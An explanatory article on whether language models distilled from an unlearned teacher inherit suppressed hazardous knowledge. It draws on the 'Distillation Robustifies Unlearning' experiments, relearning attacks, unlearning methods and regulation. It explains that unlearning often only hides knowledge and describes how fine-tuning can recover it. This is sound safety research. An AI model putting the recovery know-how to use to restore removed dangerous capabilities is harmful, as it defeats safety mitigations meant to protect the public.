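# How a distilled student's starting weights decide whether it inherits knowledge removal

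## Distillation, starting weights and knowledge removal

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it mainly to save money, since a small student costs less to run than a large teacher. The French company Mistral distilled its small Ministral 3 models from an older, larger Mistral model, according to its technical report *Ministral 3* (2026). The American company Thinking Machines Lab used its large Inkling model to train the smaller Inkling-Small, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Thinking Machines Lab выпустила открытую Inkling-Small* (2026).

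Suppose a large model has learned something hazardous from its training data, such as how to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Its developer trains it further until it stops revealing this knowledge, tests it rigorously, and publishes evidence that the knowledge is gone. The developer then distils it into a small model and ships that one to customers, but all of the evidence is about the large model. Whether the evidence also applies to the small model depends on what the small model's weights held before distillation and what it learned during distillation.

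The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, has a rule for a closely related case. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed assessment, and may then skip independent outside evaluation of the risk in question. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, the new model must score no higher on some light-weight benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the two models that could materially raise the risk. A student of a silent teacher would probably meet the benchmark condition, because benchmarks measure what a model shows when asked. The condition about known differences is harder for a distilled student to meet, and the code's examples of such differences, such as architecture, capabilities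 and safety mitigations, do not include a model's starting weights.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, counted a student distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amended act dropped that clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so a student no longer counts as a frontier model just because it was distilled from one.

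### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. Their experiments were on images and speech, but the procedure is much the same for language models. A language model reads a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Distillation then goes like this:

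1. The developer feeds a passage of text to the teacher and records its next-token probabilities at each position.
2. The student reads the same passage and produces its own probabilities.
3. A loss function measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
4. An optimiser changes the student's weights slightly, in whatever direction shrinks the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next passage.

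The teacher's weights stay fixed throughout distillation. The student's starting weights are the values its weights have before it trains on the first passage.

The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL. At one position in the text, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Training averages this over many positions. The loss is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

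In a simple example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the prompt is "Water boils at 100 degrees". The teacher gives one token a clearly higher probability than the other two. The student has just been initialized with random weights, so it gives all three about the same probability.

| Next token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 0.70 | 0.333 | 0.519 |
| Fahrenheit | 0.20 | 0.333 | −0.102 |
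| Kelvin | 0.10 | 0.333 | −0.120 |
| Loss | | | 0.297 |

A model turns a raw score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) shows that the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. In this example, the slope is −0.367 for Celsius, +0.133 for Fahrenheit and +0.233 for Kelvin. The optimiser moves against the slope, so Celsius goes up and the other two go down. One step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, changes the student's probabilities to 0.464, 0.281 and 0.255, and the loss falls to 0.126. A real optimiser can't set the logits directly. It changes the weights that produce them, and those weights also affect predictions about other text. Once the student matches the teacher, the slope is zero and the loss produces no further changes.

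Forward KL penalizes the student most where it gives low probability to a token that the teacher gives high probability, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains. Some developers prefer reverse KL, which swaps p and q and so weights each token by the student's probability. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) compares how the two behave in training.

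Everything so far assumes that the developer can see the teacher's full probabilities, which are called soft labels. The developer can instead have the teacher generate text and train the student to predict the tokens the teacher picked, which are called hard labels. If the teacher picks Celsius in the example, the target is 1 for Celsius and 0 for the rest, and the slopes are −0.667, +0.333 and +0.333. Fahrenheit and Kelvin are pushed down equally, even though the teacher gave one twice the probability of the other. Over many samples from the same prompt, the slopes would average out to the soft-label ones, but most prompts occur only once. Hinton and colleagues noted that soft labels can carry much more information per example, with less noise in the slopes.

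They also added a temperature setting, which flattens both models' probabilities during training so that small probabilities count for more. At temperature 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

A developer who owns the teacher can use soft or hard labels, but an outsider who can only send it questions can often use only hard ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times, describes distillation by outsiders, in which Chinese developers collect answers from American models and train smaller models on them.

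### What it means to remove knowledge

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose some chosen knowledge or capability and keep the rest. It uses a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. In one of the main experiments on distillation and unlearning, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used Korean text as the forget set and English text as the retain set. Korean is a convenient stand-in for hazardous knowledge because a small model can learn it and an experimenter can easily measure whether the model still knows it.

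An unlearned teacher is a model that has been through an unlearning process. One unlearning method trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Another pushes the model's probabilities on forget-set text towards uniform, so if Celsius, Fahrenheit and Kelvin were the only possible next words, the teacher would give each a probability of about a third.

When a model stops showing knowledge of a topic, that knowledge may have been suppressed or removed. Suppression means that the knowledge no longer shows in the outputs but is still in the weights, where a little training brings it back. Removal means that getting the knowledge back takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. These are the ends of a scale, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, puts a middle level between them, at which the knowledge is weaker but partly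 recoverable.

After unlearning, a model may still hold knowledge that it no longer shows in its outputs, mostly because suppressing knowledge takes much less training than erasing it. Many unlearning methods score the model on its outputs, so a small change that keeps the knowledge from reaching them improves the score as much as a thorough change that erases it. Short training runs favour small changes. In the language experiment, Lee and colleagues ran both of the methods above for 100 steps on a model that had already learned from two billion tokens. Those 100 steps are unlikely to have removed everything the model had learned about Korean.

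*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a more specific account of where the shallow change occurs. It splits a model's internal activity into dominant components, which account for most of its variation, and minor ones. According to its analysis, further training easily reverses the changes unlearning makes to the dominant components, while changes to the minor ones last better.

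A developer can't tell from questions alone whether a model has lost knowledge or is only suppressing it. The standard test is a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model on forget-set data and measures how fast the knowledge returns. The outcome depends heavily on the attacker's settings, so Lee and colleagues ran the attack at ten learning rates and used the result from whichever worked best for the attacker.

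A relearning attack can teach a model new knowledge as well as uncover what it still has. Any competent model will pick up some Korean if trained on Korean, so the result means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is with an oracle, a model trained from scratch on the same data with the unwanted material filtered out. If the unlearned model relearns far faster than the oracle, the knowledge was still there. If the two relearn at about the same speed, removal is the better description. But an oracle requires a second training run and a near-perfect filter, which is one reason much of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks.

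Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for leftover knowledge without an oracle. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly lost facts, then asked about others that couldn't be guessed from the first batch. Any knowledge that came back must already have been in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. I take this as good reason to assume by default that an unlearned teacher's knowledge is suppressed rather than removed, at least for methods of that generation.

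### Two routes into the student

A student can have hazardous knowledge because its starting weights already contained it. Distillation adjusts those weights only as far as needed to reduce the loss. A student that starts with the knowledge could learn not to express it, like the teacher, and still retain it. Lee and colleagues found that matching a teacher's outputs does not guarantee that the student's knowledge matches too.

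The other route is through the teacher's outputs, which can teach a student about things that never appear in its training examples. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits that a student trained on, and the student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After a correction for the student's tendency to predict "3" too rarely, it recognised 996. The student had learned about 3s from the teacher's soft labels on other digits, where a 2 that looks slightly like a 3 is given a small probability of being one. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) calls the general phenomenon "unseen knowledge transfer". The worry with an unlearned teacher is that its probabilities contain similar traces of the suppressed knowledge.

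These are the only two routes if the student is trained only to imitate the teacher, but developers often mix in some ordinary training on the text itself. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) gives the total loss as (1 − α) times the ordinary next-token loss plus α times the KL loss, with α between 0 and 1. When α is below 1, the student can learn hazardous material directly from hazardous documents in the distillation text, whatever the teacher predicts. A developer can prevent this by filtering out those documents or setting α to 1.

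### The possible starting points

A student's starting weights can matter in two ways. They may already hold the knowledge that was removed from the teacher, and they may descend from the same earlier weights as the teacher's. A shared origin could matter because of subliminal transfer, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that appear unrelated to that trait. Researchers disagree about whether subliminal transfer requires shared starting weights.

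| Starting point | Holds the knowledge at the outset? | Shares an origin with the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random weights | No | No |
| Random weights from the teacher's own seed | No | Yes: the same values that the teacher had before any training |
| Noised copy of the teacher | Possibly: whatever the unlearned teacher still holds, in damaged form | Yes |
| The teacher's own pretrained base, from before unlearning | Yes | Yes |
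| Unrelated base trained on unfiltered data | Probably, if the data covered the topic and the model was able to learn it | No |
| Base trained on filtered data | No, as far as the filter worked | Usually not, unless it began from the teacher's seed |

"Origin" here refers only to weights. Two models trained on the same web pages are still unrelated in this sense if each started from its own random values. Two of the rows help experimenters separate shared origin from knowledge. The model in the teacher's-seed row has the shared origin but lacks the knowledge, while the model in the unrelated, unfiltered row very likely has the knowledge but lacks the shared origin.

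Not every row works for a developer who wants a smaller model. A noised copy has as many weights as the teacher, so it costs as much to run, and reusing the teacher's seed reproduces the teacher's initial weights only if the two models have the same architecture. Mistral's method for Ministral 3 doesn't fit neatly into any row. It begins by pruning, which cuts parts out of a larger trained model and keeps the rest as the student's starting weights. This is closest to the noised copy, but pruning is meant to keep the parts that matter most, and some of those may hold the hazardous knowledge. Inkling-Small had its own pretraining before the larger Inkling became its teacher. For a model like that, the first thing to find out is what was in the pretraining data.

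## Why two students with the same outputs can hold different knowledge

A student can get hazardous knowledge from its starting weights or from its teacher's outputs, and with an ordinary unlearned teacher, it could get the knowledge from either. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, Lee and colleagues used an oracle teacher, which never had the knowledge and so could not pass it on. They trained two students to match the oracle on the same text, one starting from a model that had the knowledge and the other from random weights. Both students matched the oracle's outputs almost exactly, but the one that started with the knowledge relearned it much faster.

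### The oracle-matching experiment

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment once with languages and once with arithmetic. All the models were scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each model | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Knowledge to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Knowledge to lose | Korean | Multiplication and division |
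| Training of the model with the knowledge | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | 1,000 steps on all four operations, mixed with English text |
| Training of the oracle | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps on addition and subtraction, mixed with English text |
| Test for the knowledge to lose | Loss on unseen Korean text | Accuracy on unseen multiplication and division problems |

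The arithmetic problems were a mix of equations and short word problems about things like marbles and cookies. The model trained on all four operations got about 87% of problems right, both for the operations to keep and for those to remove.

In each setting, one student, the pretrained student, started from the weights of the model that had the knowledge. The other, the random student, had the same architecture but started from random weights. Both trained to match the oracle's full next-token probabilities, with forward KL as the loss. The training text included the material to be forgotten, and in the language setting half of it was Korean. The students therefore learned to predict Korean as badly as a model never trained on it, and in the same way. The loss fell to nearly zero for both students in both settings.

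This run was much longer than the 100 steps of unlearning described earlier. It took one pass through the English and Korean pretraining data in the language setting and 1,000 steps in the arithmetic setting, as many as the original model needed to learn all four operations.

Lee and colleagues then attacked the two students and the oracle by fine-tuning them for 500 steps on the material they were meant to lack. In the language setting, this took about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the original model's training data. In the arithmetic setting, it took about 2 million tokens, with multiplication and division problems mixed into English text. They tried ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and tested the models every five steps.

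The pretrained student relearned quickly, both in its loss on Korean and in its accuracy on multiplication and division in the arithmetic setting. The random student relearned slowly, at almost the same speed as the oracle. The pretrained student was faster at every learning rate, so the gap didn't depend on the attacker picking a good one.

The two students had the same teacher, training text and loss, so their starting weights are the most natural explanation for the gap. Both trained on the same Korean text during distillation, so exposure to Korean can't explain it. That text also gave the random student no obvious head start over the oracle, which hadn't trained on any Korean.

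The experiment is less informative about how large the gap would be in a commercial model, because its models were tiny and half of the original language model's training data was Korean. Hazardous knowledge would usually come from a far smaller share of a commercial model's data, and its traces might be easier or harder to erase.

### Why matching outputs can leave knowledge behind

The explanation for the pretrained student's fast relearning rests on three premises:

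1. Many different settings of a model's weights give the same outputs.
2. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains the student, tends to end at a setting close to where it started.
3. The distillation loss depends only on outputs, so it doesn't penalize weights that have stopped affecting them.

If all three hold, a student that starts with the knowledge will still have it after distillation, even though its outputs match the teacher's.

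Bruce Lee, the study's first author, gives an informal version of this argument in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. He argues that a network's weights support many behaviours at once, rather than storing each capability separately, and that most unlearning methods change the weights very little. When an attacker fine-tunes the model, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to reconnect the inputs to the intact machinery. Lee says that this picture has consistent empirical support, but that he has no formal argument that it must be true.

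### A model with two weights

A toy model makes the argument easier to check, though real networks are far more complicated. The toy model has two weights, a and b, and its output is their product, a·b. An output of 5 means the model shows the hazardous knowledge, and an output of 0 means it doesn't.

One student starts at a = 1 and b = 5, so its output is 5. Another starts at a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, so its output is 0.01, which is close to knowing nothing. Both train towards an output of 0, with the loss ½(ab)². If the training steps are extremely small, which mathematicians call gradient flow, the weights change at these rates:

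da/dt = −ab²

db/dt = −a²b

Therefore, a² and b² fall at the same rate, 2a²b², so their difference, a² − b², stays constant throughout training.

For the student at (1, 5), that difference is 1 − 25 = −24. Training stops when the output is 0, and with a difference of −24 this happens only when a is 0 and b is √24, or about 4.9. For the student at (0.1, 0.1), the difference is 0, so the two weights stay equal as they shrink towards (0, 0).

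Training has switched off a in the student that started with the knowledge, but has barely changed b. The slope on a is 25 at the start and the slope on b is only 5, so changing a reduces the loss faster. In this example, b is like the machinery for speaking Korean, and a is like the connection between that machinery and the output.

Suppose an attacker retrains both students towards an output of 5, with the loss ½(ab − 5)². The student that started at (0.1, 0.1) would never reach (0, 0) exactly, so assume its training stopped at (0.05, 0.05).

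| | Started at (1, 5) | Started at (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the attack | (0, 4.9) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| Output before the attack | 0 | 0.0025 |
| First slope on a | −24.5 | −0.25 |
| First slope on b | 0 | −0.25 |
| Output after one step of size 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.0028 |
| Time to reach an output of 4.5, under gradient flow | 0.09 | 0.98 |

The two students' outputs are almost identical before the attack, but the first slope on *a* is about 100 times smaller for the student that started at (0.1, 0.1). After one step, the other student is almost a quarter of the way back to 5.

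The slopes differ a hundredfold, but the slower student needs only about 11 times as long to reach 4.5 because it speeds up as its weights grow. The gap also depends on the optimiser. Lee and colleagues pretrained their models with AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's updates according to the recent size of its slopes. In a simplified version where both weights move by the same fixed amount at every step, the slower student needs only about two and a half times as many steps to reach 5. The toy model therefore explains why the pretrained student should relearn faster, but can't predict how much faster.

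### Does training end near where it started?

The first premise, that many weight settings give the same outputs, is the safest of the three. In the toy model, every setting with a = 0 gives an output of 0, whatever b is. In a real network, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, note that students with identical supervision but different random starting weights can end up with different final weights. They contrast this with ordinary linear regression, where the best setting is unique and the starting weights make no difference.

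The second premise is harder to establish. In the toy model, the nearest setting to (1, 5) with an output of 0 is (0, 5), and the student ends up very close to it. There is no general guarantee that large neural networks behave this way. Even in the toy model, the result depends on small steps. If the student at (1, 5) trains with a step size of 0.1, it overshoots, swings back and forth a few times, and settles at about (0, 2.6). It loses almost half of b, which would leave a later attacker less to work with. Training with large steps can therefore destroy some unused machinery by accident. In the arithmetic setting, the matching run had a higher peak learning rate than pretraining (0.0007 versus 0.0004), but the pretrained student still relearned quickly.

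Earlier evidence on the same premise comes from image classifiers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a small classifier into a student with the same architecture. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights, but students that started from random weights chose the same top label as the teacher on only about 79% of their training images.

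They then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Plots of the loss showed that this student had ended up in the same basin, or valley of low loss, as the teacher, while students with a smaller share of the teacher's weights had ended up in a different one. The starting weights decided which solution each student found, even though all the students trained on the same outputs.

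Starting students from the teacher's untrained weights made no such difference. These students had internal activity slightly more similar to the teacher's, but they agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from unrelated random weights. In this experiment, what the teacher's weights had learned mattered much more than sharing an origin with the teacher.

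Stanton and colleagues wanted students to copy their teachers more faithfully, and starting near the teacher helps with that goal. They didn't test for hidden knowledge. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) found that distillation generally weakened the effect of training that had made a teacher less reliant on misleading shortcuts in its data. They recommend starting the student from the teacher's weights as one way to preserve more of that effect. For a developer who wants to keep some of the teacher's knowledge out of the student, this starting point is a risk because it may preserve that knowledge too.

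### Would longer training or weight decay erase what is left?

The third premise, that the loss doesn't penalize unused weights, is true by definition if the developer trains only on the teacher's outputs. In the toy model, a student at (0, 4.9) could train towards 0 forever without b changing, because the slope of the loss with respect to b is zero.

Real training is noisier, because each step uses only a small sample of the text. Suppose this noise makes the value of a fluctuate around zero, with a typical size of 0.01. The slope on b is then no longer exactly zero, and b gradually shrinks. Halving b would take about 7,000 units of time, whereas a took about 0.2 units to fall from 1 to 0.01. Longer training might therefore eventually erase unused machinery, but far more slowly than it hides the knowledge.

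Lee and colleagues' matching runs were already long by the standards of their models' pretraining, but they did not close the gap. Stanton and colleagues also found that extra training did little to overcome a bad start. Increasing training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images only from about 79% to 83%, even though the loss was still pushing the student towards the teacher. Once a student matches its teacher, the loss no longer pushes it to change, even if it still holds knowledge it doesn't use.

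Weight decay could remove unused machinery more directly. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that help reduce the loss keep their size. In the toy model, it would leave a at 0 and shrink b towards 0. But Lee and colleagues used weight decay in the language setting, at the common value of 0.1, and the pretrained student still relearned Korean quickly. They used none in the arithmetic setting.

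A weight decay of 0.1 is too weak to erase much in a single run. If the matching run used AdamW, as pretraining did, each update multiplied every weight by 1 minus a tenth of the learning rate, which fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004 during the run. The batch size implies roughly 1,500 updates if most passages were close to the maximum length, so a weight that did nothing useful would have lost only about 3% of its size. With much shorter passages, there would be more updates and the weight might shrink by closer to 10%, but halving it would still take many such runs.

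Even a very long run with weight decay would not erase weights that the student still uses. If some of the weights that support Korean also support English, training on the English half of the text will keep them from decaying. This follows from Bruce Lee's point that weights support many behaviours at once, and I think it is the stronger reason to doubt that weight decay would solve the problem.

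Adding noise makes the process more destructive. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends a model's weights with fresh random ones, which combines weight decay with noise. After enough rounds, the weights have the same distribution as those of a newly initialized model. If each round replaces 1% of the weights' values with noise, about 5% of the original signal remains after 300 rounds. On its own, this would destroy the model's English as thoroughly as its Korean, so the developer also has to train the model to keep what it should know.

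In one theoretical case, a student can also start with the knowledge and still lose it. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) describes a method that shrinks a model's weights, repairs the damage, and uses the result to estimate what an oracle would predict. The method then distils that estimate into the model and repeats the process. The paper proves that the model's weights converge to the oracle's, but only in a linearized setting, which treats changes in a model's outputs as proportional to changes in its weights.

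That assumption removes the problem the toy model illustrates. In a linearized model, the effect of each weight on the output is fixed, so one weight can't switch another off. Two versions of the same linearized model that give the same outputs on the attacker's text will also relearn it at the same speed. In the toy model, the effect of a depends on the size of b, which is why b can stay large without showing in the output. Lee and colleagues' pretrained student gave nearly the same outputs as the oracle but relearned much faster, which suggests the linearized setting leaves out something important about real networks.

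### Stored knowledge or useful features?

Fast relearning shows that the pretrained student's weights were a better starting point for learning Korean, but it doesn't show exactly what they contained. They might have held Korean vocabulary and grammar, or only general features that help with learning any second language. The pretrained student had also trained on twice as many tokens as the oracle before the matching run began, which might have helped.

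The distinction hardly matters to an attacker who wants a working model. The pretrained student relearned much faster than the oracle, so it fails the test for removal either way. The distinction matters more for a secret or a specific set of instructions, where general features might make the information easier to learn without containing any of it.

There is good evidence that specific information, including the facts that Deeb and Roger recovered, can survive unlearning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples was around 50% after unlearning, but fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contained none of them, brought it back to nearly 100%. Training on other images can improve a classifier's guesses about new ones, but such a complete recovery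 suggests that much of the information was still in the weights.

For languages, the best evidence comes from speech models. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained models on one language and then switched them to another, much as a child adopted from abroad might stop hearing the language of their birth. When later trained on German, models that had learned it before picked it up faster than control models whose earlier language was English. Since the control models had also learned an earlier language, general practice with languages can't explain the whole advantage.

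The researchers also swapped groups of layers between a model that had lost a language and one used for comparison. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process sound before the model identifies distinct speech sounds. This suggests that the model retained mostly information about the sounds of German, which is specific to the language but much less than a knowledge of its words. This information also survived training on a new language, which is a harder test than Lee and colleagues' matching run, where the student had nothing new to learn.

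A similar control would help settle what the pretrained student's weights held. An experimenter could train a model on English and Japanese, match it to the same English-only oracle, and then teach it Korean. If it learned Korean as quickly as the pretrained student did, the pretrained student's advantage would come mostly from general features or extra training. If it learned more slowly, the difference would measure what the pretrained student had kept from its earlier training on Korean.

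## Students that start from random weights

The oracle-matching experiment used a teacher that had never learned the hazardous knowledge. A developer who had such a model could release it directly. Most developers have only an unlearned model, which probably still holds much of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested whether a student with random starting weights also resists relearning when it copies this kind of teacher. They tried three unlearning methods in both the language and arithmetic settings. In all six cases the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

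### How Unlearn-and-Distill works

Lee and colleagues call the method Unlearn-and-Distill. It has four steps:

1. The developer trains a model on everything, including the hazardous material.
2. A short unlearning run, with a small forget set and a small retain set, turns this model into the teacher.
3. The developer creates a student with random weights. In these experiments it had the same architecture as the teacher.
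4. The teacher and student read the original pretraining text, hazardous passages included, and the student trains to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities, with forward KL as the loss.

The student can copy the teacher's unlearned behavior without acquiring the suppressed knowledge because the student's loss depends only on the teacher's outputs. In the two-weight toy model, an unlearned teacher might have weights of (0, 4.9) and an output of 0. The student's loss doesn't depend on the 4.9, so a student that starts at (0.1, 0.1) still ends up near (0, 0).

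The same reasoning applies to Korean. Suppose the teacher gives every token the same probability whenever the text is Korean. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits is then the student's probability for that token minus that constant, so the word that comes next in the text doesn't affect it. The student could therefore train on a billion tokens of Korean without learning which words tend to follow which. It would have to learn to recognise Korean, because its predictions should be uniform there and not in English, but recognising Korean requires much less knowledge than writing it.

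Bruce Lee offers a more general account, which he labels speculative, in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. He suggests that networks interpolate within the range of their training examples, and that a student starting from random weights inherits no internal structure and has to build it from the teacher's outputs alone. If those outputs show only safe behaviour, the hidden capability may lie outside the range the student learns, and the student would have to extrapolate to reach it.

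Both versions of the argument require that the teacher's outputs carry little of the suppressed knowledge. How far this is true depends partly on the unlearning method the developer used on the teacher.

### Three ways to unlearn the teacher

The method described earlier that makes a model predict the forget set badly is called Gradient Difference, or GradDiff. Its loss is

L = −L_forget + L_retain,

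where both terms are the ordinary next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If that probability is 0.7, the ordinary loss is 0.36, and if it is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The ordinary loss has no upper limit, so GradDiff can keep lowering its own loss by making the model more and more wrong about the forget set.

Maximizing Entropy, or MaxEnt, has a natural stopping point. Its loss is

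L = L_uniform + L_retain,

where L_uniform is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities on forget-set text and a uniform distribution. Once the model gives every token the same probability, this term stops pushing.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity instead of its outputs. Its loss is

L = L_misdirect + L_preserve.

L_misdirect pushes the activity in certain layers towards a random direction on forget-set text, while L_preserve keeps the activity close to that of the original model on retain-set text. Lee and colleagues applied RMU to layers 5 to 11 of their 14-layer models. This loss doesn't specify the model's predictions on forget-set text, so they depend on how the later layers process the scrambled activity.

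GradDiff and MaxEnt each ran for 100 steps in the language setting and 10 in the arithmetic setting, while RMU ran for 500 steps in both. Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method and kept the one that best balanced forgetting and retaining. For language, the table shows the range across all eight rates. For arithmetic, it shows the MaxEnt and RMU teachers used for distillation, and GradDiff at its best-balanced rate.

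| | Loss on English | Loss on Korean | Accuracy on addition and subtraction | Accuracy on multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.75% |
| GradDiff | 4.99 to 5.08 | 30.6 to 35.1 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt | 4.94 to 4.99 | 11.3 to 12.4 | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| RMU | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.3 to 11.3 | 61.5% | 6.75% |

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a loss of about 12.5. MaxEnt raised the Korean loss almost exactly to that level and barely damaged the model's English. GradDiff raised it much further, to 35. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct Korean token a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, much worse than uniform guessing. RMU damaged English the most, and even at its strongest setting, the model remained slightly better at Korean than uniform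 guessing.

GradDiff was also hard to control in the arithmetic setting. At a learning rate of 0.000007, the model still got 83% of multiplication and division problems right, but at 0.000008 it got 1.5% right. This looks more like a sudden change than a gradual loss of knowledge.

### How fast the students relearned

Lee and colleagues ran the relearning attack described earlier on the unlearned teacher, the student distilled from it, and an oracle model trained on filtered data.

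The teachers relearned the removed knowledge quickly, as unlearned models usually do. Their students were significantly more resistant to relearning, both on average across the learning rates and when the attacker used the best rate at each point. Some students relearned at close to the oracle's speed. The clear exception was the RMU teacher's student in arithmetic, which resisted much better than its teacher but much less well than the oracle.

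The team says that even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under this attack. At best, a random start forces the attacker to do roughly as much training as it would take to teach the skill from scratch.

The student started from random weights, but it also trained for much longer than its teacher, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. The student trained for as many steps as the original model, while the teacher had only a short unlearning run. Long training on outputs that don't show the removed knowledge probably doesn't explain the student's greater resistance to relearning, because the pretrained student in the oracle-matching experiment trained for just as long as the random one and still relearned quickly.

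Together, the two experiments are good evidence that random starting weights matter and that an imperfect teacher can be good enough to produce a resistant student. The matching experiment alone did not rule out that only a teacher without the knowledge could do so.

### Why one student did worse

The RMU teacher in arithmetic had lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and still got 6.75% of multiplication and division problems right, which it was meant to lose. The MaxEnt teacher did better on both, with 79.5% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.25% on multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method's success can depend on how well the teacher separates what it should keep from what it should lose.

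No other learning rate would have let RMU remove multiplication and division while preserving addition and subtraction. At the lowest rate, the teacher scored 75.75% on addition and subtraction but still scored 22.75% on multiplication and division. At a rate high enough to reduce the multiplication and division score to 2.5%, it scored only 44.25% on addition and subtraction.

The leftover multiplication ability is the more plausible cause of the student's faster relearning. A student that has lost some ability at addition should, if anything, have less to build on when an attacker teaches it to multiply. But the gap between 6.75% and 1.25% is small. All the accuracies Lee and colleagues report are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test of 400 problems. If so, the RMU teacher got 27 right and the MaxEnt teacher got 5.

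Guessing could account for some of those answers. The division problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, so a model that knew only this could get about one in twenty right by luck. A score of 6.75% is therefore weak evidence that the teacher could still multiply or divide. Accuracy also counts only the answer the model gives, while the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that nearly always answers wrongly might still give the right answer a much higher probability than chance. Removal methods other than RMU could also leave a teacher that appears to have lost knowledge but leaks it through its outputs.

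The language results complicate the explanation. RMU balanced forgetting and retention poorly there too, at every learning rate. English loss rose by at least half a point, and Korean loss never reached the level of blind guessing. Yet Lee and colleagues describe only the arithmetic student as disappointing. Either leftover knowledge does less harm in the language setting, or something specific to RMU in arithmetic caused that student's poor result. RMU never directly trains the outputs on forget-set text, so the scrambled activity could still produce predictions with some useful structure.

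An experimenter could separate these explanations with another teacher from the same sweep. At its lowest learning rate, MaxEnt produced a teacher that scored 86% on addition and subtraction and 12.75% on multiplication and division. This teacher kept more of the unwanted skill than the RMU teacher did, but had almost no other damage. If its student also relearned quickly, leftover knowledge would be the likely cause, whereas a student that resisted relearning would suggest that the cause was RMU itself.

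Damage to wanted skills matters to a developer regardless of how it affects relearning. The student trains to match the teacher everywhere, so it also copies the teacher's mistakes. A student that matched the RMU teacher would get only about 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, compared with 87.5% for the original model.

### Is this data filtering under another name?

A sceptic could argue that Unlearn-and-Distill is a roundabout way of filtering the training data. An unlearned teacher roughly produces noise on passages that look hazardous and predicts as before on the rest. A student trained on those outputs learns normally from the harmless passages and learns nothing useful from the others. The result should be close to training a classifier to spot hazardous passages and leaving them out of the training data.

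This account explains why the best students relearn about as slowly as the model trained on filtered data. It also explains why a poor teacher yields a poor student, since a poor teacher filters out only some of the hazardous knowledge. The developer therefore needs a teacher that suppresses this knowledge throughout the distillation text, and a short list of test questions covers very little of that text. Wherever the teacher fails to suppress the knowledge, it predicts as it did before the removal, and the student learns from those predictions.

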